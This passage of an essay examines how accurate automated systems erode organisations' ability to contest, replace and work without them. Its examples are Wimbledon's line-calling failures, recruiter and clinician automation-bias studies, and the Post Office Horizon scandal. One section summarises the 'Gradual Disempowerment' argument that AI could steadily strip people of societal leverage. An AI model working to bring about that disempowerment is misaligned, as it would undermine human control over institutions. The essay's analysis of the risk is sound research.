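# Keeping the ability to contest, replace and operate without an AI system

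## The three abilities and how accuracy can erode them

An organisation that hands a task to an accurate automated system usually gets better work for less money. It can also lose three abilities it had when people did the task, often without anyone deciding that it should. The *ability to contest* means being able to find out that a particular output is wrong, say so, and have it changed. The *ability to replace* means being able to move the work to another system within a tolerable time and cost. The *ability to operate without* means being able to do the work to an acceptable standard without any such system. The three abilities together, as shown by tests and not only by documents, are the organisation's *operational independence*. Hospitals, banks and armed forces now face this problem with artificial intelligence (AI), but other automated systems can cause it too. One small, well-documented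 case involves a system used in tennis, whose owners insist that it is not AI.

### Wimbledon, 6 July 2025

From 2007 to 2024, line judges at Wimbledon called the ball in or out, and a player who doubted a call could ask for a review by Hawk-Eye, a set of cameras that tracks the ball and computes where it landed. Under review systems of this kind, players can usually make three unsuccessful challenges per set, according to Tennis New Zealand's *Review Official*. News came in October 2024 that the All England Club, which runs the championships, would drop the line judges after 147 years and let the cameras make every call. Fortune (2024) called this "a pivot to AI". *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system* (Fendrich, 2025) reports that the club's chief executive, Sally Bolton, later objected to the term. She said that the cameras call the lines automatically,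 but people have to make sure that the system is running.

BBC's *Wimbledon announces change after line call controversy* (2025) describes the new technology as an "enhanced" version of the system that had handled challenges, with 12 cameras on each court and 50 operators at 144 screens in a hub in the grounds. Challenges ended when the line judges left, since there was no longer a human call for the machine to check. The club provided no way to check the machine's calls.

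On 6 July 2025, Russia's Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova was playing Britain's Sonay Kartal in the fourth round on Centre Court. At 4-4 in the first set, an operator mistakenly switched off the ball tracking on part of the server's side of the court. The club first said that this had affected only the disputed point, but later that day it corrected this to a whole game, according to the BBC's *'Human error'*. The system missed three calls during that game, according to the club's statement in The Journal. The chair umpire, Nico Helwerth, made two of them, although nobody had told him that the tracking was off.

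The remaining ball was a Kartal backhand that landed well beyond the baseline when Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game. The system announced "stop" twice instead of calling the ball out. Helwerth halted play, consulted the review official (who works with the tracking equipment) and ordered a replay of the point. Kartal won the replayed point and then the game, but Pavlyuchenkova recovered to win the set and the match.

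Bolton said the umpire could have ruled on the ball himself, as he had on the two earlier ones, and she assumed he had not seen it properly. Pavlyuchenkova said he told her after the match that he thought it was out. The former champion Pat Cash, in remarks reported by Front Office Sports' *Wimbledon's Rollout of Automated Line Judges Has Been Rocky*, found it "mind-boggling" that he had not called it. The club maintained that he had followed the established process. So the umpire had the authority to overrule, and perhaps had judged the ball correctly, but he did not make the call.

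The chair umpire could not look at the ball again. The club had no video review for officials, and the BBC explained that the big screens essentially replayed what the tracking system had determined. Television viewers therefore had better evidence than the umpire. The Associated Press report *Wimbledon says a call on a shot that landed out was missed* (Lethbridge Herald, 2025) attributed the replayed point to this lack of video review, since the club had scrapped the old review procedure along with the line judges.

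Those few minutes involved all three abilities. Pavlyuchenkova noticed the error at once and said so, but she had no procedure for getting the call changed, so the ability to contest failed at its last step. She told the WTA, the women's tour, that she sat waiting to hear "in" or "out" and instead heard "Replay the point". No second system replaced the cameras. The substitute was one man who did not know he was on duty for those lines. He still made two of the three calls, so the ability to operate without the cameras was much reduced but not lost.

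Replacement looks more feasible over a season than it did during the match. The International Tennis Federation (ITF) keeps a public register of the systems that have passed its tests, and several vendors compete. A change would still take planning, because the ITF's *Electronic Line-Calling Systems* (2026) requires vendors to pass a separate accuracy test for grass and limits each classification to the configuration that the testers evaluated.

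By the next day, the club had removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually. "We didn't need to put line judges back on the court again," Bolton told reporters, according to Fendrich. "We needed the system to be active." The change was a sensible fix for that fault and should prevent the same mistake, but it gave players no way to challenge calls and umpires no second source of evidence.

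In 2026 the club added video review on six courts, with no limit on the number of requests. Players can use it to contest an umpire's judgement calls, such as whether the ball bounced twice or touched a player's racket, but they cannot use it to contest an electronic line call, according to SuperSport's *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). The club also put "out" and "fault" signs on the scoreboards after feedback on the first year, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Wimbledon introduces video review on six courts for this year's tournament* (2026) reported.

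Then, on 24 June 2026, part of the qualifying venue at Roehampton lost power. The line calling failed and play stopped on every court for around an hour, according to CNA's *Line calling system glitch halts play at baking hot Wimbledon qualifying*. Tennis New Zealand's *Lulu Sun falls just short after bizarre stoppage at Wimbledon qualifying* (2026) described how Sun, of New Zealand, spent more than an hour waiting on a set point. Removing an off switch does not protect the system from a power cut, and line judges would have needed no electricity.

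### Reliability, availability and sovereign control

The former British number one Tim Henman defended the cameras after the Kartal match. "The technology, when it's activated, works extremely well," he told the BBC. The words "when it's activated" distinguish how well the cameras work when they are on from how reliably they are on, which are easy to confuse.

*Reliability* is how often a system's outputs are correct while it is running. For its top class of systems, "gold", the ITF requires correct decisions on every test ball that lands within 100 mm of a line's edge, give or take 5 mm, and no more than one missed or incorrect call in 12 hours of live operation. A system at that limit would miss or get wrong one call in every six two-hour matches. At Wimbledon in 2025, some players, including Jack Draper and Emma Raducanu, doubted particular calls, while the club said it had full confidence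 in the tracking. Under that year's rules, players had no remedy, however good their case.

*Availability* is the share of time in which the organisation can use the system, whatever the cause of an interruption. The tracking was unavailable for part of one game in July 2025 and for about an hour in June 2026, and inaccuracy does not seem to have caused either interruption. The ITF's term "reliable" is closer to this sense, meaning that a system works for long periods without fault or breakdown. The ITF's gold class requires a proven back-up that can restore line calling within five minutes, for example after a power failure at the venue. If the system at Roehampton held that classification, it fell far short of this requirement.

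A vendor can avoid an ITF penalty by showing that a failure had causes outside its control. That is fair to the vendor, but a tournament that wants to know how exposed it is still has to count the hour of failure.

The distinction between errors and outages matters because outages can come all at once. An error rate of 1% spreads thinly over a year's work, and most days go normally. Availability of 99% may mean outages spread just as thinly, or three and a half days in a row without the system. An organisation can absorb scattered errors with a little checking, but to get through those three and a half days it needs a *fallback*, meaning people, procedures or a second system that can take over.

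*Sovereign control* is the power of an organisation or state to decide which version of a system it uses, what limits the system has, where it runs and whether it keeps running, without another party's consent. The All England Club appears to have considerable control, since the off switch it wanted removed was gone by the next day. A hospital that rents an AI model on a supplier's servers may have very little, because the supplier can alter the model overnight or retire it, however accurate it has been.

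An organisation can have this kind of control and still depend on the system. The club could set the rules for its own line calling but still could not hold a tennis match for an hour. Conversely, a firm with no say over its supplier may cope quite well with losing the system if its staff still do part of the work by hand every week.

### Four routes from accuracy to dependence

The three abilities erode because of how people and organisations behave once they have good reason to trust a system, not because of accuracy itself. At Wimbledon, much the same cameras increased the ability to contest for eighteen years, because players could use them to challenge a line judge's calls. The erosion happens in at least four ways.

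One way accuracy can erode these abilities is that people stop practising. Suppose an office handles 1,000 cases a year and its staff deal only with those that the system gets wrong. At 90% accuracy they handle 100 cases a year, and at 99.9% they handle one. The remaining cases are also likely to be unusual, so they are poor practice for the ordinary work that would return all at once in an outage. This loss of unaided skill through lack of practice is called *deskilling*, and there is some clinical evidence for it from colonoscopy in Poland. New recruits are in a worse position than veterans because they have no earlier skill to fall back on.

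People also stop checking, and up to a point they are right to. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that a check would catch, *L* the loss from an error that slips through, and *c* the cost of a check. Checking an output is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

As the system improves, *p* falls and *c* stays the same, so at some point a sensible manager calls off the checks. Meanwhile *d* probably falls too, because people who rarely find an error look less hard for one. An experiment with recruiters has found this drop in effort. Together, these changes can let more errors through than before. If a system errs in 5% of cases and staff catch four in five of those errors, 1% of cases go out wrong. If an upgrade then cuts the system's error rate to 2% and the staff stop checking, the share that goes out wrong doubles to 2%. These figures are invented,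 and an upgrade to 0.5% would leave the office with fewer errors even without checks. In either case, the office loses the people who could have told it that a given output was wrong.

Third, engineers and managers build other systems around the one that works. When a tool is wrong one time in ten, people have to check its output before it is used, and the organisation can disconnect the tool at that step. If the tool is wrong only one time in ten thousand, its output can feed straight into the next process. The designers of that process then leave out whatever used to cope with a wrong or missing input, such as the form for manual entry or the tray where doubtful cases waited. Wimbledon's new scoreboard signs, which also depend on the tracking, are a harmless example. Each new connection adds to the *switching cost*, which is everything it takes to move to another system, including rebuilding,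 recertifying and retraining.

Finally, somebody cuts the budget for the old method. A fallback costs roughly the same every year, and the better the main system is, the less anyone sees the fallback used. The cut tends to fall on *parallel running*, in which the old method works beside the new one so that someone can compare the results. In the ITF's procedures, parallel running is part of the evaluation. Before a live system can earn gold classification, it runs in the background at a tournament, in parallel with any officials on court, and then calls a real tournament with line umpires and a review system as back-up. Once classified, it needs a technical back-up but no line umpires.

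The budget argument confuses reliability with availability, which is probably the most important mistake in this area. A fallback's value depends on how often the system will be unavailable, but the evidence that persuades people to cut it is nearly always about reliability. Better accuracy removes one reason for needing a fallback, which is that the system may be wrong too often to use. It does not make power cuts, operators' mistakes, a supplier's bankruptcy or a government order any less likely. An organisation that dismisses its trained staff because accuracy has risen from 99% to 99.9% will face fewer errors, but it will be less able to keep working when one of these other events makes the system unavailable.

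The routes reinforce one another. Without a budget there is no practice, and without practice the checks become less useful, which makes them the next thing to cut. The damage can also spread beyond the organisation that makes the saving. The French Open is the only one of the four Grand Slam tournaments that still uses line judges, according to The Indian Express' *Wimbledon joins US Open, Australian Open in introducing VAR-like technology* (2026). While it does, another tournament could hire people with current experience at that level. If it stopped, that group would presumably disappear within some years, without any single tournament having decided that it should.

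### From the control room to society at large

The reasoning goes back to "Ironies of Automation", a short 1983 paper on industrial process control by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. Bainbridge starts with the designer who regards the human operator as the weak part of a plant and automates whatever can be automated. This leaves the operator mainly to watch the automatic system and take control when it fails.

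Bainbridge argued that people do both jobs badly under those conditions. Vigilance research had found that people can watch a display effectively for only about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. If the computer weighs more variables than the operator can, and faster, the operator cannot follow its decision and can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. Taking over is harder still, because manual skill fades without use and a working knowledge of the plant comes from running it and seeing the results. She observed that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. Her last irony is close to this section's thesis: the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the largest investment in training. Her remedies included regular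 spells of manual control and practice on simulators.

She argued from the human-factors research of the time and did not measure how much skill operators lost. Her argument gives good reason to expect skill loss in a modern office or clinic, but no way to estimate how large it will be.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues applied a related idea to whole societies in "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025). They claim that economies, states and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems come to do this work better and more cheaply, those who decline to use them will lose ground to those who do, and people will lose leverage as they become less needed. This can happen without any system malfunctioning or turning hostile. People also can't count on one institution to correct another, because wealth earned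 through AI can buy influence over law and culture. They think the loss of leverage could become irreversible.

Who could choose otherwise depends on the scale. The management of a single organisation can decide to pay for a fallback. In a competitive market, a firm that pays for one has higher costs than its rivals, and there may be nobody who can decide for all of them. The weak point in the argument is the link between being needed and having influence. Retired people do little paid work, yet they hold property and votes, and governments attend to them closely. It is an open question whether that would survive in a society where hardly anyone's labour was needed. Kulveit and colleagues make a conceptual argument about this but do not test it.

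### When losing a skill does no harm

A respectable opposing view is that giving up an unaided skill is often a gain. Most tools made some skill redundant, and hardly anyone wants those skills back. Few engineers today can use a slide rule, for example. They used the time it would have taken to learn on something more useful, and it would be odd to call the profession less capable as a result.

Line judging may well be a skill of this kind. The ITF points out that the ball moves at high speed and touches the ground for less than a hundredth of a second, and that even the mark it leaves can mislead. People were never very good at judging this. It would be hard to justify the cost of keeping a full set of line judges in training all year to guard against a possible hour's delay in qualifying.

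For tennis, the view seems right about the ability to operate without the system, but much less convincing about the ability to contest. The club could have kept player challenges even after giving up the skill, because Centre Court now has video review that can show a ball like Kartal's backhand again. The club has chosen not to let players use it for that.

When calculators replaced slide rules, engineers lost the ability to work without a calculating device but kept the other two abilities almost intact. They own their calculators, so no manufacturer can withdraw them, and a calculator from another maker can replace the first or check its answers within seconds. This is a large part of why the loss did so little harm. An organisation that relies on a single supplier's AI model for work that none of its staff can now judge has none of this protection. Whether the loss of a skill is harmless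 therefore depends less on the skill than on what else the organisation can still do and how long its work can wait.

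## Recruiters who checked less when the AI was better

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested whether people check less as an AI system improves. He hired 181 professional recruiters through an online freelance platform, gave similar recruiters systems of different quality, and watched how they worked. The study still seems to be a working paper. Harvard's own summary, the HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, still cites it as a 2022 working paper.

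### The experiment

The recruiters all had at least a year's experience. Dell'Acqua paid them their usual hourly rate, $40.25 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. Each read 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whether to invite each candidate to an interview, based only on mathematical ability. Dell'Acqua built the applications from the OECD's international survey of adult skills, which includes a mathematics test, so he knew the right answer for each candidate.

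Dell'Acqua divided the recruiters at random into four groups of 45 or 46. One group worked without AI. The others saw a recommendation on each candidate from a system that was right about 75% of the time ("Bad AI"), about 85% of the time ("Good AI") or almost always ("Perfect prediction"). The instructions gave the recruiters their system's accuracy. They judged four applications without AI and eight with it, getting feedback each time, and then 32 more without feedback. He based his main results on those 32. He excluded 19 recruiters who failed a simple attention check, which left 5,184 decisions.

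He measured accuracy as the share of correct decisions, and also on a ten-point scale that gave the most credit to recruiters who were both right and confident. He measured effort by the time spent on each application and the number of clicks, since recruiters had to click to open each part of a CV. The figures below add his estimated effects to the average for the group without AI.

| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Near-perfect AI |
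|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the recommendation | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Ten-point accuracy score | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

The paper's main result is that recruiters with the 75% system did better than recruiters with the 85% system, but the evidence for this is thin. The gap in correct decisions is one percentage point, and a gap that large would occur by chance about half the time (p = 0.52). The gap on the ten-point scale is about 0.2 points, which is borderline statistically significant (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls). The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger, at 11 seconds per application (p < 0.01), although there is no clear difference in clicks.

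The times also suggest a different story from the paper's title. Recruiters with the 85% system spent about as long on each CV as recruiters with no AI, while those with the 75% system spent about 50% longer. This is better evidence that a mediocre system made recruiters more attentive than that a good one made them less attentive. The recruiters also weren't simply calculating how much effort was worthwhile, since those who knew that their system was right more than 99% of the time still spent 19 seconds on each application and overrode it in about 15% of cases.

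Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, argues more bluntly for taking people out of simple prediction tasks like this altogether. The 85% system would have scored 85% by itself, but the score was about 74% when a recruiter made the final decision, so the recruiters must have introduced more errors than they corrected. He also notes that the instructions differed in more than the accuracy figure. They said one system had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording may partly explain the result. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, but is more hopeful about the result on time.

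Popular accounts have overstated the finding. In a passage of *Co-Intelligence* that Collins quotes, Ethan Mollick claims that recruiters with the better AI made worse decisions than recruiters with none, but Dell'Acqua estimated that they did slightly better. Dell'Acqua also claims in his abstract that recruiters with the weaker AI learned to work with it and improved, yet their advantage over the group without AI was about the same in the first 16 of the main applications as in the last 16. The benefit of the weaker AI did seem to come mostly from recruiters who described themselves as experienced.

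### What a check is worth

The theory behind the experiment, that checks stop being worth their cost as errors become rarer, is more robust than the accuracy result. Suppose a check costs £4 in staff time, an error that slips through costs £1,000, and a check catches four errors in five. Checking a wrong output then saves £800 on average, so each check is worth £800 times the error rate.

| Error rate | Expected gain from one check | Worth £4? | Errors that get through in 10,000 outputs |
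|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | £80 | Yes | 200 |
| 1% | £8 | Yes | 20 |
| 0.1% | £0.80 | No | 10 (no checks) |

The break-even point is an error rate of 0.5%. At 0.6%, the staff check everything and 12 errors get through. If an upgrade lowers the rate to 0.4%, they stop checking and 40 errors get through.

Dell'Acqua proves a general version of this. In his model, the machine gives each candidate a score between 0 and 1, and the recruiter uses it to estimate the chance that the candidate is good. A right decision is worth 1. Investigating further always reveals the truth but subtracts *C* from the recruiter's payoff, so the recruiter investigates only when the probability is between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.1, that range is 10% to 90%. In a pool where half the candidates are good, a score of 0.8 from a fairly imprecise machine (a precision of 2 in the model) means an 80% chance that the candidate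 is good, so the recruiter investigates and gets the answer right. The same score from a more precise machine (a precision of 3) means a 94% chance, so the recruiter accepts the candidate without investigating and is wrong 6% of the time.

In the model, joint accuracy is perfect when the machine is useless, because the recruiter always investigates, and when the machine never errs. It is lower in between. The model makes the strong assumption that effort always reveals the truth, even though recruiters working without AI were only 72% accurate. Dell'Acqua acknowledges this simplification and expects a more realistic curve to look like a J instead of a U.

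Stopping the checks can still be the right decision. In the example, the office at 0.6% spends £40,000 on checks and £12,000 on errors. The office at 0.4% spends £40,000 on errors and nothing on checks, so it is £12,000 better off even though more mistakes get through.

This calculation leaves out that an employee may do all the work of a check but bear only a tenth of the loss from an error. Such an employee stops checking once the error rate falls below 5%, long before the employer would want them to. At an error rate of 1%, 100 errors then get through instead of 20.

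It also assumes the error rate is known, but an office learns that rate mainly by checking. If a supplier's update raised it from 0.1% to 1%, checks would be worth their cost again, but an office that had stopped checking might not find out until customers complained. Checking a random sample of 300 outputs in 10,000 would cost £1,200 and would find two or three errors at the higher rate and usually none at the lower one. The sample is worth its cost mainly for what the office learns about the system, so a manager who values each check only by the error it might catch will cut it.

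### Attention and bad advice

Incentives explain only part of the behaviour. Psychologists call poor monitoring of an automated system that people have come to trust *automation complacency*. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 people flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any it missed. The routine's detection rate either stayed constant, at a high or a low level, or switched between low and high every ten minutes.

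After about 20 minutes, people whose automation was constantly reliable or constantly unreliable caught substantially fewer of its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. The calculations above would not predict this result for constantly unreliable automation. When monitoring was the only task, people did it very well whether or not reliability varied. An employee who approves AI outputs between other duties is therefore probably a worse safeguard than one who does nothing else, at least for half an hour.

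*Automation bias* is the related tendency to accept a system's advice despite contrary evidence. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, it affects experts as well as novices, and neither training nor instructions prevent it. A recent trial in Pakistan supports this. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a preprint, reports on 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using and critically evaluating AI. They diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

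Doctors given sound advice scored 84.9% and those given altered advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with altered advice, it was about 28 points on each. The trial had no group without AI and no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the flawed advice was worse than none or how much the training helped.

An earlier mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?*, came closer to testing a system that has earned trust. Twenty-seven radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a supposed AI product, then 40 more, 12 of which were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

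Even people who recognise the right answer do not always act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation with trainees in breast imaging. In 19.4% of the cases that they had classified correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, the trainees still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. The umpire at Wimbledon may have done something similar when he thought a ball was out but did not call it.

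Other studies find people more sceptical of AI. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed first readings by either an AI system or another radiologist. The odds that they would correct a wrong reading were about twice as high when it came from the AI. This fits Dell'Acqua's account better than it first appears, because the AI was the weaker first reader (74% accurate against 84.5%) and the radiologists had seen its performance figures. Even with this vigilance, final accuracy was lower when the AI read first.

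In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, most of the radiologists contradicted the AI in 86 instances and were right in 76 of them. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they failed to object when they should have. Readers in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* accepted 70% of the AI's misses and about three quarters of its false alarms. Even so, the AI raised their overall performance from 69% to 90% on a standard measure where guessing scores 50%. A hospital that looked only at the overall score would have no reason to worry about its staff's ability to contest a reading.

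The evidence on why people defer is mixed too. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more when an output is harder to verify, as one would expect if they weigh the effort of checking. But *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites work on chest X-rays in which clinicians had good reason to check, because they had heard that the system was unreliable, and still followed its wrong advice.

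### Remedies

One possible remedy is to have people record their own judgement before they see the AI's advice. Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested this with 70 clinicians and a customised GPT-4 in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and those who answered first and then revised their answers scored 82%. The trial was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, so the trial doesn't settle whether judging first helps people catch bad advice.

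When clinicians answered first, their answers also affected the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. An organisation that wants two independent opinions has to keep the human's answer from the AI as well.

The clinicians' initial answers, which they gave using only conventional resources, scored 75%. Whether or not judging first improves accuracy, a hospital that kept such answers could track how well its staff work without the system.

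Warnings aimed at particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 preprint, 72 doctors with AI training received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations for six cases, with errors planted in three. Half of the doctors also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating that the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Doctors can use the rating to see where a check is most likely to find an error. However, they then depend on three more models, and the light would presumably stay green if all three shared the error.

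Planted errors could be a remedy as well as a research tool. If the true error rate is 0.1%, adding deliberate errors to 2% of outputs would raise the value of a check from 80p to about £17 for an employee whose manager rewards each catch as if the error were real. Someone would then have to remove the planted errors that staff missed. The closest method that has been tested is the varying automation in Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment, which did keep people more alert. Dell'Acqua's suggestion that firms may not want the best available AI is harder to defend on his own numbers, because recruiters with the weaker system spent 11 more seconds per CV for a gain in correct decisions that could easily be due to chance.

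### From an hour's work to an organisation

Dell'Acqua's recruiters worked alone for about an hour, and the Pakistani doctors for 75 minutes. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised evidence on diagnostic AI uses fixed written cases or structured tasks. These designs are good at showing that the quality of advice changes what an individual does, but they cannot show whether a colleague would have caught the error the next day, or whether staff would have learned over several months where the system tends to go wrong. They also miss slower harms such as the loss of unaided skill.

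The error rates in these experiments were also too high to represent a very accurate system. Outside the near-perfect condition, the AI was wrong in roughly 12% to 50% of cases. At an error rate of 0.1%, the 7,964 judgements by Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have included about eight AI errors, far too few to measure how many people catch. The calculation predicts that checking will collapse at error rates this low, which are the hardest to study.

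Organisations also have their own reasons to rely on AI outside experiments. In *Resume-ing Control* (2026), recruiters justified adopting generative AI mainly by citing efficiency or profit and the fear of falling behind competitors. Some used it even though they said its output was often worse than their own. *Resume-ing Control* warns that deskilling may eventually erode the ability to repair a hiring process that relies too much on AI, but it infers this from what recruiters said and did not measure their skill. One recruiter still searched for candidates by hand because that gave the best results. This habit preserves a fallback, but an employer who saw it only as duplicated work could easily end it.

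## The Post Office Horizon system and the presumption that the computer was right

Horizon is accounting software, not AI. The Post Office began installing it in branches across the UK in 1999, and it uses fixed rules to calculate how much cash and stock each branch should hold. A programmer with the code and the records could in principle trace any of its figures to a cause, which is often impossible with a large AI model. The case is useful because courts and a public inquiry have documented it in far more detail than any comparable AI failure so far. It also shows that people can lose the ability to contest a system even when its outputs can in principle be fully explained.

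Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed shopkeepers, run most Post Office branches. At the end of each accounting period they counted their cash and stock and compared the total with Horizon's figure. If the count was lower, the Post Office usually demanded that the sub-postmaster make up the shortfall. Many sub-postmasters were also prosecuted for theft, fraud or false accounting. The Post Office brought most of these prosecutions itself, so it was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

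Counts of the convictions differ. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) gives a reported figure of more than 900 between 1999 and 2015. Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe* gives more than 700, probably because it leaves out cases that other authorities prosecuted. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) began in 2020, gained statutory powers in 2021 and published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system*, the report found that about 1,000 people were prosecuted and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. Some 236 went to prison. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* reports that a further 10,000 people can claim compensation because the Post Office made them cover losses that never happened.

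### How sub-postmasters lost the ability to contest

Many sub-postmasters said that Horizon's figures were wrong, but they rarely had the means to show it. Without that, they had little chance of getting the figures changed.

Just as Horizon arrived, the law made it harder for sub-postmasters to challenge computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on a computer-produced document in court to show that there were no reasonable grounds for believing improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document. In 1997 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended repealing the section, partly because it believed that most computer errors are either obvious at once or caused by someone entering the wrong data. Parliament repealed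 it in 1999. Since 2000 the criminal courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, as the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains.

The Law Commission's reasoning works for an obvious error such as a garbled printout, but it fits Horizon badly because a fault could leave a branch with a plausible balance that was thousands of pounds out. The reasoning also cast suspicion on the sub-postmaster, because it implied that any error nobody could see had most likely come from the person who entered the data.

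A defendant can rebut the presumption with evidence that the software may not have been working correctly. The party relying on the software's output then has to prove that it was. This was circular for sub-postmasters, who needed some sign of a particular fault to justify asking for the system's records, when those records were the place to look for one. Probable Futures, an academic project on AI in law enforcement, cited sub-postmasters' inability to rebut the presumption when it urged the ministry to shift the burden of proof towards developers and prosecutors.

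Fujitsu, the Japanese company that supplied and ran Horizon, held the detailed records. A sub-postmaster could print reports in the branch but could not inspect the underlying audit data. The Post Office could ask Fujitsu for extracts, though its contract included only a limited number each year. Some Fujitsu staff could insert or alter transactions in a branch's accounts remotely, without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office denied this for years. During that time, a sub-postmaster who said that nobody in the branch had made an entry was in effect accusing the branch's own staff of lying.

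Expert evidence did little to correct the imbalance. When anyone gave technical evidence about Horizon in a prosecution, it was usually a Fujitsu engineer, so the supplier was vouching for its own product. At Seema Misra's trial in 2010, the defence had its own expert, but he could analyse only the data that the Post Office and Fujitsu disclosed. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison. An independent expert without independent access to the data can raise general doubts about a system, but can hardly show what happened in one branch in one month.

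The Post Office could not examine the system properly either, because it had little technical capacity of its own to check Fujitsu's answers. When a sub-postmaster blamed the software, it mostly had to ask Fujitsu, which had the most to lose from the answer. The Post Office could still have noticed how many people were making the same complaint, but being unable to check the system was also convenient for it. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the inquiry, found that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that Post Office officials should have known, City AM reports. In his view, managers at both "maintained a fiction" that the data was accurate.

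The weight each explanation deserves is unsettled. By mid-November 2026 the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry had published only the first volume of its report, which covers the human cost and compensation. Williams left the question of fault for later, according to The Independent's *First Post Office inquiry report stops short of attributing blame*. He wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) that the five remaining volumes would appear together and were still some months away. The police, who are focusing on 15 suspects, are waiting for those volumes before they set out their timetable.

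### What it took to overturn the figures

Sub-postmasters seldom succeeded against Horizon individually and made progress only when they could combine their cases. Computer Weekly published the stories of seven of them in May 2009, and sub-postmasters formed an action group that September. More than 500 eventually joined a group claim against the Post Office. In *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Mr Justice Fraser of the High Court decided questions about the software that both sides had agreed to put to him. According to the *Summary of the Horizon Issues Judgment*, these questions included whether Horizon was "robust" and whether its bugs could cause discrepancies in branch accounts.

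The judge found for the sub-postmasters. According to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*, he ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that it had caused shortfalls. The claimants' barristers, Green, Donnelly and colleagues (2020), concluded in *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* that a party needs a realistic case with carefully prepared expert and factual evidence. That advice is sound for a party that can afford to follow it. The Post Office settled for £58 million, and most of the money went on legal costs.

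The judgment established that the system could have caused shortfalls, but not that it had caused any particular one, so the criminal convictions still stood. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of them after finding that the Post Office had seriously failed to investigate and to disclose what it knew. Hundreds more remained, and in May 2024 Parliament passed a statute quashing convictions en masse. This was a remarkable step for a legislature, and can fairly be read as an admission that the ordinary way of correcting wrongful convictions could not cope with so many.

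### Why 99.9% accuracy proves so little

Even an honest and well-informed prosecutor could have misread Horizon's accuracy and drawn the wrong conclusion from a shortfall. Suppose 10,000 branches each balance their accounts once a month, for a total of 120,000 balances a year. Suppose also that software errors cause a false shortfall in 0.1% of these balances, theft causes a real one in another 0.1%, and nothing else causes shortfalls. There would then be 120 false shortfalls and 120 thefts each year. Although the system is right 99.9% of the time, an unexplained shortfall is as likely to come from a software error as from theft.

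A witness could truthfully give a jury that last figure, and the jury could easily take it to mean a 99.9% chance of guilt. That mistake treats the defendant's branch as if someone had picked it at random. Prosecutors looked only at branches with reported shortfalls, and that group includes all of the software's false alarms and hardly any of the months when it worked.

If *s* is the share of branch-months with a false shortfall and *t* the share with a theft, the chance that the software is to blame for a given shortfall is

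*s* ÷ (*s* + *t*).

The answer depends as much on how honest sub-postmasters are as on how good the software is.

| Software errors | Thefts | False shortfalls a year | Real shortfalls a year | Chance that the software is to blame |
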